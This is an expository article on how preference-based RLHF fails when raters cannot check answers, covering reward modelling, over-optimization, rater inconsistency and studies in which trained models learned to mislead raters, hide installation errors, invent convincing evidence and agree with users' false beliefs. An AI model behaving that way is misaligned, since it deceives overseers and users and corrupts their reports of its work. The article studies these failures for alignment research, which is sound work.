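# Reward signals for questions raters cannot verify: the limits of preference data

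## Preference labels and the questions raters cannot check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer uses many of these judgments, called preference data, to train a reward model that predicts which answer raters would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF was central to developing InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that came shortly before ChatGPT, and preference data is still a standard part of training chat models.

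Preference data record raters' opinions of answers. For a birthday poem, an opinion may be enough. For a proof, a career plan or an account of a family quarrel, the rater's opinion stands in for something she often cannot check, such as whether the proof is correct or how the plan will turn out. Developers increasingly train models for work that few people can check, so it matters what a model learns from approval that nobody has compared with the facts.

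### From a comparison to a reward

The running example in Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comes from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on answers from many language models. The prompt asked who the South African president was. One model gave only the name of Jacob Zuma, who had left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised the user to check the latest sources. The rater chose the second reply. That choice, stored with the prompt and the two replies, is one item of preference data. Some developers also ask raters how much better one answer is. Lambert's textbook, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes five-step and eight-step scales for this. The developers who used the eight-step scale still reduced the ratings to binary labels before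 fitting the reward model.

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the language model imitates good answers that people wrote. Comparisons come next, partly because most people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. The reward model is itself often a language model, with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the reward r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, connects those numbers to the labels:

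$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(A)-r(B)))}$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the raters' labels most probable. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a reward of zero has no special meaning.

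In an invented example, a prompt asks a language model to prove a lemma, and the model can give one of three answers: an unfinished attempt, a correct proof that is hard to read, or a polished proof with a wrong sign in the middle. Out of 100 raters, 88 prefer the correct proof to the unfinished attempt, so the gap between their rewards is ln(88/12), or about 2. When 100 raters compare the correct proof with the polished one, 73 miss the wrong sign and prefer the polished proof, a gap of ln(73/27), or about 1. If the unfinished attempt's reward is set at 0, the correct proof scores about 2 and the flawed one about 3.

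Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of high-scoring answers. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is a weight τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single prompt this problem has an exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ). Suppose the starting model gives the unfinished attempt 60% of the time, the correct proof 39% and the flawed proof 1%. A smaller τ means harder optimization:

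| Penalty weight τ | Average reward | Correct proof | Polished, wrong proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.81 | 39% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.73 | 78% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 82% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 2.58 | 42% | 58% |

The average reward rises in every row, but the share of correct proofs doubles and then falls by half. Over-optimization is the point at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Most of the early gain comes from dropping unfinished attempts, which the raters judged correctly. Once those are gone, the score can rise only if polished wrong proofs replace correct ones.

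Liu and colleagues explain the penalty as a guard against this kind of drift, in which the language model learns to exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward model. A reward model may mispredict what raters would say about unusual answers, and more labels will help with that. In the invented case, however, the reward model predicts the raters perfectly, but the raters share a mistake. Another ten thousand labels would measure the 73% more precisely without correcting this systematic error. Lambert lists several biases that raters are known to pass on to models, including preferences for longer answers, certain formatting, particular opening words and agreement with the user.

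A verifiable reward comes from checking the answer itself, such as by running unit tests on a program or comparing the answer with a known solution, rather than from a rater's opinion. A working proof checker would give the correct proof 1 and the other two answers 0, so the flawed proof would earn nothing no matter how strongly training optimized for the reward. Developers can also turn such checks into preference data. In mathematics, as Lambert notes, the chosen answer can be a correct one and the rejected answer an incorrect one. Preference data therefore has the same format whether its labels come from checks or from raters' impressions.

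### Why a rater cannot verify an answer

Some checks take skill or time that the rater does not have. A very large example came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematics problems, produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* offered formal versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. OpenAI acknowledged that proofs without a formal check may contain errors, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

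One of the manuscripts addressed whether Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds are algebraic. OpenAI published it for mathematicians to read, not as a rating task, but a rater comparing it with a rival attempt would see the same definitions, lemmas, citations and confident conclusion as any other reader. The wrong sign would not be apparent. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew this manuscript and two others a day after the release because the error had broken an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Someone might have read a dependent paper carefully without seeing the step that failed. Accounts differ on who caught the mistake. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited its own internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica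 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

Experts were not much better able than ordinary raters to judge many of these papers. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of interest, only one of them formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and could not understand it. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes machine-written proofs in which a crucial mistake is deep in a tedious calculation, where it is easy to miss.

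OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, and Leech and colleagues regard such revisions as normal for frontier mathematics. On 29 November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals and about 42% of main results formalized. It quoted Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. If those figures are current, people still have to read the proofs to check more than half of the main results.

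Lean can provide a verifiable reward, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement it checks is the one the mathematicians cared about. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the set, although they thought there was little room for a mismatch in the best-known result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, whose formal statement is nine lines long. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September proof on the Navier–Stokes equations did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does express a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

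Social questions are also hard to verify because the rater often has only an interested party's account. For example, someone might write, "My sister wants half of what our mother left, though I was the one who looked after Mum for six years. Is she being unreasonable?" The rater sees this message and two replies, one of which might take the writer's side while the other asks what the sister did in those years. The sister may have paid for the care, or offered to come and been refused, but the rater can't ask her. Even a rater with thirty years' experience in family mediation would know no more than anyone else about what the sister did. Disputed public claims raise the same problem whenever the prompt and the answers contain only one party's evidence.

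The problem is worse if the person with the grievance is also the rater. One bias Lambert warns of is sycophancy, agreeing with the user's stated beliefs at the expense of truth. He also relays a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who wrote the prompt should be the one who labels the answers. Separating the two roles is awkward in a long conversation, because the next turn has to follow from the chosen answer.

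For long-horizon questions, the evidence needed to check an answer does not exist yet. Suppose a user asks, "I'm 38 and have two years' savings. Should I give up accounting and retrain as a nurse?" A rater can judge whether a reply takes the savings into account, sounds realistic and is kind, but not whether the accountant will qualify, like the wards, or run out of money in the second year. If the accountant does retrain, a rater who waited could learn some of this, but could never learn how another decade of accounting would have gone.

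There is no agreed method for settling conceptual questions such as "If a machine held every memory of a dead man, would it be him?" The rater sees both arguments in full, and there is no absent witness or later event to wait for. She can still notice a contradiction or a bad analogy, and researchers can measure how far experts agree when they rate such arguments.

Real questions often combine these difficulties. Whether a city should build a flood barrier involves engineering that most raters cannot follow, conflicting claims by residents and contractors, and a result that may take forty years to arrive. These difficulties should still be distinguished because they have different remedies. A week with a specialist may settle the engineering questions, but it cannot show the rater how the barrier will perform over forty years. When there is a fact that the rater cannot observe, she has to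 rely on a belief about it, and theorists of partial observation study how the reward changes when that belief is wrong.

### What the rater had observed

Feedback is outcome-tested if a rater gives it, or somebody scores it, after observing the result that the answer was about. An untested opinion is a judgment that nobody has compared with any observed result. The same person can supply both.

Suppose a careers adviser compares two replies to the accountant and prefers the one that recommends nursing. Her preference is an untested opinion, however good an adviser she is. Four years later, the accountant writes a letter saying that she qualified as a nurse, hated the work and left. If the adviser then rates the two replies again in light of the letter, her new rating is outcome-tested. If the developer instead scores her original rating against the letter, that rating becomes outcome-tested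 too, even though it hasn't changed. One bad result does not prove that the advice was bad, since sound advice can end in bad luck, but the adviser's preference has now been compared with evidence that could count against it.

Whether an opinion has been tested does not depend on the rater's expertise. A beginner who runs a program and watches it crash has a tested opinion of it, while a professor who only reads the program and finds it elegant does not. Most stored feedback does not show this difference. Many chat products have the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that Lambert describes, and a click from a user who has just read the answer looks the same as a click from a user who has tried it. A developer who wants to tell them apart has to record what the user knew when they clicked.

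First Proof, a challenge made up of ten research-level mathematics problems, shows how an opinion about a proof can begin to be tested. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at all ten and conceded that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI had been confident in one attempt that was later judged incorrect. How well such a reversal tests the original opinion depends on what the reviewers found. If they were only uneasy about the proof, that would be another opinion, but if they identified a step that fails, others could confirm it. The same applies to models that act as raters. When the writer in Information Age asked ChatGPT about one of October's high-profile results, it called the result "a serious hallucination". That verdict is also an untested opinion,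 and its firm wording is not evidence that it is right or wrong.

### Taste and fact

On a question of taste, the developer is trying to learn what people prefer. If nine in ten readers prefer one poem about a goldfish to another, the developer has learned what those readers like, and there is no further fact the readers could have missed. They may be a poor sample of the people who will use the model, but asking more and different people will reduce that problem. On a question of fact, a preference is only evidence about which answer is correct, and its value depends on whether the raters could see anything that bears on the fact.

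One pair of answers can raise both sorts of question. Lambert gives the example of a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. He compares a poem that a model wrote with the letter instruction to one it wrote without it. A few lines of code can check the first letters. Lambert also finds the second poem weaker as a poem, which code cannot check.

The sorts are harder to separate in the label on the two replies about the South African president. The winning reply had the right name, but it was also longer, more courteous and more careful, and you cannot tell from a single label which of these the rater was rewarding. A reward model fitted to many such pairs will reward whatever tends to accompany the chosen answer. If careful, courteous replies are usually also the correct ones in the data, the model will reward care and courtesy in themselves,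 including on prompts where the rater cannot check the name.

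## How raters' mistaken beliefs enter the reward

Suppose five raters each judge which of two answers is correct, and each has a 60% chance of being right. A majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time, and with 101 such raters this rises to about 98%. Adding raters helps because their errors are random, so different raters are wrong on different occasions.

Now suppose the wrong answer looks better, as the polished proof with the wrong sign did, and each rater has only a 40% chance of being right. Because the error is systematic, adding raters makes the wrong verdict more likely. A majority vote of five raters is right about 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

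If a developer fits a reward model to comparisons of which 40% favour the correct answer, the correct answer's fitted reward minus the wrong answer's is ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. After 100 comparisons the 95% margin of error is about 0.40, so the data barely rule out a tie. After 10,000 the margin is about 0.04. The extra labels only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. She can't detect the error from the labels alone, because a 60–40 split looks the same whether the 60% are right or wrong.

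These figures assume that raters err independently on any given question. If all five had read the same misleading article, their five votes could be little more informative than one. Raters' average accuracy is also not enough to predict how often the majority will be right. Suppose they are right 80% of the time on two-thirds of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Their average is still 60%, but a majority of five is right about 65% of the time, and no panel can exceed 67%, because even a large one gets nearly all of the harder third wrong. Some scoring methods can recover an answer that most raters miss, but they require more information from raters than a vote.

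### From observations to rewards

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain how a rater's false belief about what an AI system did becomes part of the system's reward. They study partial observability, where the rater sees only some of what happens when the system acts. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software on a user's computer, and the rater reads the log afterwards.

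Everything that happens in one run of the assistant is a sequence of states, s. The rater sees only the observations O(s), which here are the log. Different runs can leave the same log, so she forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each run that might have produced it. Each run also has a true return G, the total reward it would earn if she judged it with full knowledge. Since she doesn't have full knowledge, she values the log at the average return of the runs she thinks possible, weighted by how likely she thinks they are:

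$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\,G(s')$$

When she compares two logs, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with these averages in place of the rewards.

Naive RLHF, as Lang and colleagues use the term, fits the reward model as though the rater had seen the runs themselves. With unlimited comparisons, it learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of the true return G. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy (the assistant's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs. The policy the rater would want has the highest average true return, J. An assistant can raise J_obs by doing better work or by leaving logs that the rater associates with better work.

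The two averages would agree if the rater knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and training also keeps changing the policy she would have to know.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For any run, the rater's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Her underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are the averages of these two errors, respectively, over the runs that a policy π produces.

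A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it looks better to the rater (higher J_obs) and she overestimates it by more (higher E⁺). It shows overjustification, relative to the reference policy, if the rater underestimates it by less (lower E⁻) and its true return J is also lower. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining what she did last week. Her adviser ends up well informed, but they have no time to discuss what to do next.

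Their theorem takes the truly best policy as the reference. Suppose each state always produces the same observation. If the truly best policy doesn't maximize J_obs, and the policy that naive RLHF selects doesn't maximize J, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. From the definitions,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=E^{+}(\pi)-E^{-}(\pi)$$

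The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so moving to it raises the left side. The right side must rise too, which requires E⁺ to rise or E⁻ to fall. Since J_obs has risen, a rise in E⁺ is deceptive inflation, and since J has fallen, a fall in E⁻ is overjustification. "Deceptive" here describes a difference between averages, so a policy can fit the definition without any intention to mislead.

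In the software example, the assistant first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can stop there or go on to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add code to the command to suppress error messages. The rater dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts a further r. With r = 1, the return is 11 for a success, −4 for a failure that appears in the log, −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for stopping after the driver.

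A log that mentions only the driver could mean that the assistant stopped or that it hid a failure. If the rater thinks these equally likely, she values the log at half of 1 plus half of −5, which is −2. That is better than the −4 she gives a failure she can see. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time:

| What the assistant does after the driver | True return, J | Return the rater perceives, J_obs |
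|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Naive RLHF selects the third policy, although the second is truly best. The rater overestimates the third by 1.5 on average, so this is deceptive inflation. She already thinks there is a 50% chance that a quiet log conceals a failure, but naive RLHF favors hiding errors whenever she puts that chance below 5/(5 + r), or about 83% here.

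More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver, for a return of 1. If the rater is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure, she values stopping at −4.4. Attempting the installation openly has an average return of −2.5, which she estimates correctly because the log shows the result. Naive RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to her than a quiet log. This is overjustification, and it occurs here even though the rater doesn't overestimate the return of either option.

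In a second example, the assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally prints no message. If the rater is 90% sure that silence means success, naive RLHF selects a policy that never tries to install NumPy, because the assistant gets most of the reward for success without risking a visible error. If she is only 10% sure, it selects a policy that prints a long log she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues simulated the rater in both examples. The learned policy switched exactly where the algebra predicted in the first example, and did so with four exceptions in the second.

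The theorem concerns policies that are optimal after unlimited comparisons, and it doesn't quantify the loss. It also assumes a single rater with fixed wishes who computes an expected return. Lang and colleagues admit this is unrealistic but call it optimistic, since they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. They extend the argument to direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They cite experiments in which training on the judgments of time-limited raters produced misleading language models.

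### When a model of the rater's beliefs can help

A developer who knew what the rater believed could look for rewards that explain the rater's choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of the two examples. The belief-aware method found the best policy in three of them, while naive RLHF had found it in none.

In the case in the table above, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The rater's choices therefore depend only on the average of the rewards for the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks they are equally likely, a reward of 10 for both leads to the same labels as a reward of 0 for success with errors left visible and 20 for success with errors suppressed. The second pair of rewards would train the assistant to suppress errors, and comparing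 more logs could not rule that pair out.

Lang and colleagues state the general condition in linear algebra, writing the rater's beliefs as a matrix **B** with a row for each possible log and a column for each possible run. If **B** maps a change in the returns to zero, that change averages to zero under her beliefs whichever log she sees, so her choice probabilities stay the same. The ambiguity is the set of all such changes that could also result from altering the rewards of individual states. If the only change in this set is zero, the labels and the belief matrix together determine the true return up to a constant.

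The NumPy example has no ambiguity in this sense, even though the rater cannot tell a silent success from no attempt. Every state in a run where the assistant stops after installing Python also occurs in runs with distinctive logs, so her comparisons of those runs determine the return for stopping. The developer can then use her valuation of the ambiguous log and the probability she gives to stopping to calculate how much she values a successful installation.

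When there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. If ambiguity remains, knowing the raters' beliefs may not help and can even hurt. One of the three successes occurred despite remaining ambiguity, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. In another of their examples, some return functions that fit the labels lead to policies even worse than the one naive RLHF selects.

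The belief matrix is hard to specify in practice. Nobody reading a log of several thousand lines assigns a probability to every sequence of events that might have produced it, and two raters will not read it the same way. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole sequences with beliefs about features, such as whether a proof is correct. Each feature has a true strength in a given run or answer, and the rater has a belief about that strength. Her value for an answer is the sum of her rewards for the features, each weighted by the strength she believes it has. The true return is the same sum, weighted by the true strengths.

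This also covers raters who see everything but misunderstand it. Lang and Forré give the example of a rater who can see an entire proof attempt but lacks the competence to tell whether it is correct. The earlier theory does not directly cover this case because it is about missing observations.

The three invented proofs from the introduction show how the correction would work. The unfinished attempt had a fitted reward of 0, the correct but hard-to-read proof 2, and the polished, wrong proof 3. If the features are correctness and polish, and raters believe both finished proofs are correct but only the wrong one is polished, then correctness must be worth 2 and polish 1. With the true features, the correct proof keeps its reward of 2, while the wrong one, which is only polished, drops to 1. This corrects the ranking without changing the labels. If every finished proof had looked both correct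 and polished, the labels would have given only the total of 3, with no way to divide it between the two features. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such ambiguity remains. One way to achieve this is for raters' beliefs to vary enough, across everything they see, to span the combinations of features that can actually occur.

The correction requires knowing what the raters believed and which proof was correct, and the labels supply neither. Lang and Forré first assume that the developer knows both, then relax the requirement for an exact model of the raters' beliefs. A substitute is enough if it is complete and "covers" the true belief model, meaning that it can represent every pair of returns and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest that future experiments build this substitute from the internal representations of large pretrained models, which may already contain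 features that translate into the ones people use. If those representations do not distinguish correct proofs from merely polished ones, the labels will be just as hard to interpret.

### Labels without a settled judgment

Both theories assume that a label expresses a fixed wish, even if the rater was wrong about the facts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether such a wish always exists. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up an opinion from whatever the wording brings to mind.

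Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had rated very similar material more than once. They used two datasets, PRISM, the source of the South African president example, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (about 20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (about 36%) in PluriHarms.

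In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person scored the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, differently on different occasions. One rater scored a polite response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning they saw no plausible basis for a preference, and 14 as preferences the rater constructed on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

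These 44 cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. They acknowledge that the classification also depends on their own reading of each exchange. A rater might score the same greeting differently after seeing better or worse replies to it, and their coding scheme has no category for this.

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that make nearly the same request in different words. On three pairs they judged equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Raters as a group also scored the first version about 15 points higher than the second. Either the two requests are less alike than Ghafouri and colleagues thought, or the wording moved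 many raters in the same direction, in which case adding more raters would not remove the effect.

The less consistent half of raters also scored prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority's harm label changed on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who keeps such raters, treating them as random noise, would therefore get more permissive labels.

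The filtered labels are not necessarily better. Someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain some of the link between consistency and severity even if consistent raters judge no better than others. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that inconsistency persisted among people who had passed attention checks and that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted it, so a developer could not easily screen for it in advance. PluriHarms contains harm scores for single prompts, and choosing between two answers may be easier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

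In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested comparisons directly, using the choice-blindness method from psychology. In the original experiments, people chose between photographs of faces, and most did not notice when the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs before asking them to explain their choice. Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose the better answer in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. For four of the pairs, Wu used the next page to show them the answer they had rejected, tell them they had selected it and ask them why.

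Participants failed to report the swap in 182 of 200 trials (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of their swaps. One of them had picked an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. After the swap, they praised the accuracy of the answer they had rejected, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

The written explanations suggest that many people remembered more than the 91% rate of missed swaps implies. In 69 of the 200 trials, people did not object to the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original answer. In 42, the reasons fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 they were too vague to fit either. Language models did the first round of this coding. Wu's 95% interval for the rate of missed swaps, 86% to 94%, treats the 200 trials as independent. Each participant supplied four of them, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

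The experiment shows that a developer cannot confirm a label by asking the rater to explain it, since many people will explain a choice they never made. It does not show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the answers were swapped after participants had chosen. A person can have good reasons for preferring one answer and still not notice when she is shown the other. More direct evidence about the labels is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

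Replacing people with language models did not reliably solve the problem. Wu told fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always corrected the claim, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu stated a model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

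Wu also tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model by reversing some of the labels in HH-RLHF before training. Random reversals move a preference towards an even split but not past it. If 60% of labels favour an answer and random errors reverse 30% of all labels, about 54% still favour it. This may be why reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered the accuracy of the smaller of Wu's two reward models by only 0.9 percentage points. The gaps between that model's rewards shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were reversed (33% for the larger model), so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss most of the damage.

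Wrong labels did the most harm on close calls, the pairs with small reward gaps. When Wu reversed a random 30% of the labels, the smaller model's preference changed on about 20% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps changed its preference on 40%, while reversing those with the largest gaps changed it on only 23%. Questions that raters cannot check may well produce many close calls, although Wu did not test that.

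Developers can find some unsettled judgments by asking a rater the same question twice or by rewording it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such checks, but point out that they cannot detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative when the developer meant emotionally supportive. The checks also miss stable false beliefs, because a rater who overlooks the same sign error every time she reads a proof will give consistent answers.

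## What training on untested approval does to technical and social answers

If raters consistently make the same mistake, a language model can learn to exploit it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks where they could check raters' verdicts against known correct answers. The experiment is two years old, it used small models, and a 2026 critique disputes its design, but it used human raters and measured both their approval and the answers' correctness.

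### Approval without correctness

The first task, reading comprehension, used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages averaging around 5,000 tokens (word pieces). Three to five people had settled each correct answer without a time limit. Wen and colleagues kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests. Problems had 34 tests on average.

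Thirty-five native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, rated the reading answers. They had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students with Python experience rated the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts, such as $3 rather than $1.50 on a reading question. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

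Training on these verdicts would have been too expensive, so the models trained on cheaper rewards meant to resemble them. For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. The task-specific one learned from other people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. For programming, they had too few ratings to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest unit tests. This is technically a verifiable reward, but it checks too little. In a pilot study, raters had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63).

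A rater approved an output if she was more than 50% confident that it was correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
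| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up less accurate than chance. Their error rate rose by 15.6 points while approval rose by only 6, so if correctness stayed about the same, they must also have rejected more correct answers. Approval and overestimation rose together, a pattern Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

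The raters used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become lazier. The result also did not come from a few gullible people, because between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after training, depending on the reward.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the raters' written comments suggest that the trained one invented more convincing evidence and no longer argued for one answer while choosing the other. The comments also suggest that the trained programming model wrote tangled code that raters struggled to read, so they relied on their own tests. In one case, both versions wrote incorrect programs. The earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test the rater wrote,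 while the trained version's passed only 26.8% but passed every test the rater wrote.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained on the true reward, which was 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, and had raters judge 160 of the 250 questions again. This time correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. The training procedure could therefore improve the models when the reward identified correct outputs, so a general fault in the reinforcement learning is unlikely to explain the main result.

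The control also shows that approval can be a misleading measure of progress. The models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the true reward gave no credit for a good argument, and raters often marked themselves unsure. A developer who chose between the two training runs by approval would have picked the less accurate model.

### A failed replication

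In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report problems they found in the experiment's code while trying to build on it. On the reading task, the reward models scored each argument without access to the passage it was about. The model in training received only about the first 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of an average passage. GPT-4o, used to compare the full and shortened passages, classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. When they reran the original setup, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

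They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. Preference training improved accuracy here, since the general reward model had learned from people's comparisons rather than an answer key.

To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but again withheld most of the passage. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the passage accounts for most of the improvement. They report that reward hacking had already disappeared in this run, but they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls, so a run in which reward rises and accuracy stays at chance would not count, although it would be close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

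In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the original forum version of the critique, Wen's team said they left out the passage deliberately, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article. Their data give this some support, because raters who had the passage for three minutes were still wrong more than 40% of the time before RLHF. The defence is weaker for the model in training. If it cannot find the answer, it can raise its reward only by arguing better, and a developer who has the passage would normally give it to the model. The control does not settle this dispute, because it replaced a reward that lacked the passage with one based on the correct answer, and did not test a reward from raters who had read the passage properly.

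Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings, and they retrained only one of the three setups. For programming, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and that programs could not exceed 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. They did not test that explanation. These limits are less likely to be the main cause if the control run also had them, because raters became more confident and better calibrated when the model trained on the full set of tests.

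The remaining result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Real raters approved more wrong answers after training, but on the reading task, usually neither the model nor its reward had access to the facts. A developer can correct that for reading comprehension by supplying the passage.

### Why training can move accuracy either way

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the model agrees with it with probability p. If the developer optimizes only lightly, the change in that probability is approximately

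$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,p(1-p)\,\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

where τ is the penalty weight from the introduction and the last two terms are the average rewards for answers that agree with the user and answers that correct her. Agreement rises if agreeing answers earn more on average and falls if corrections do.

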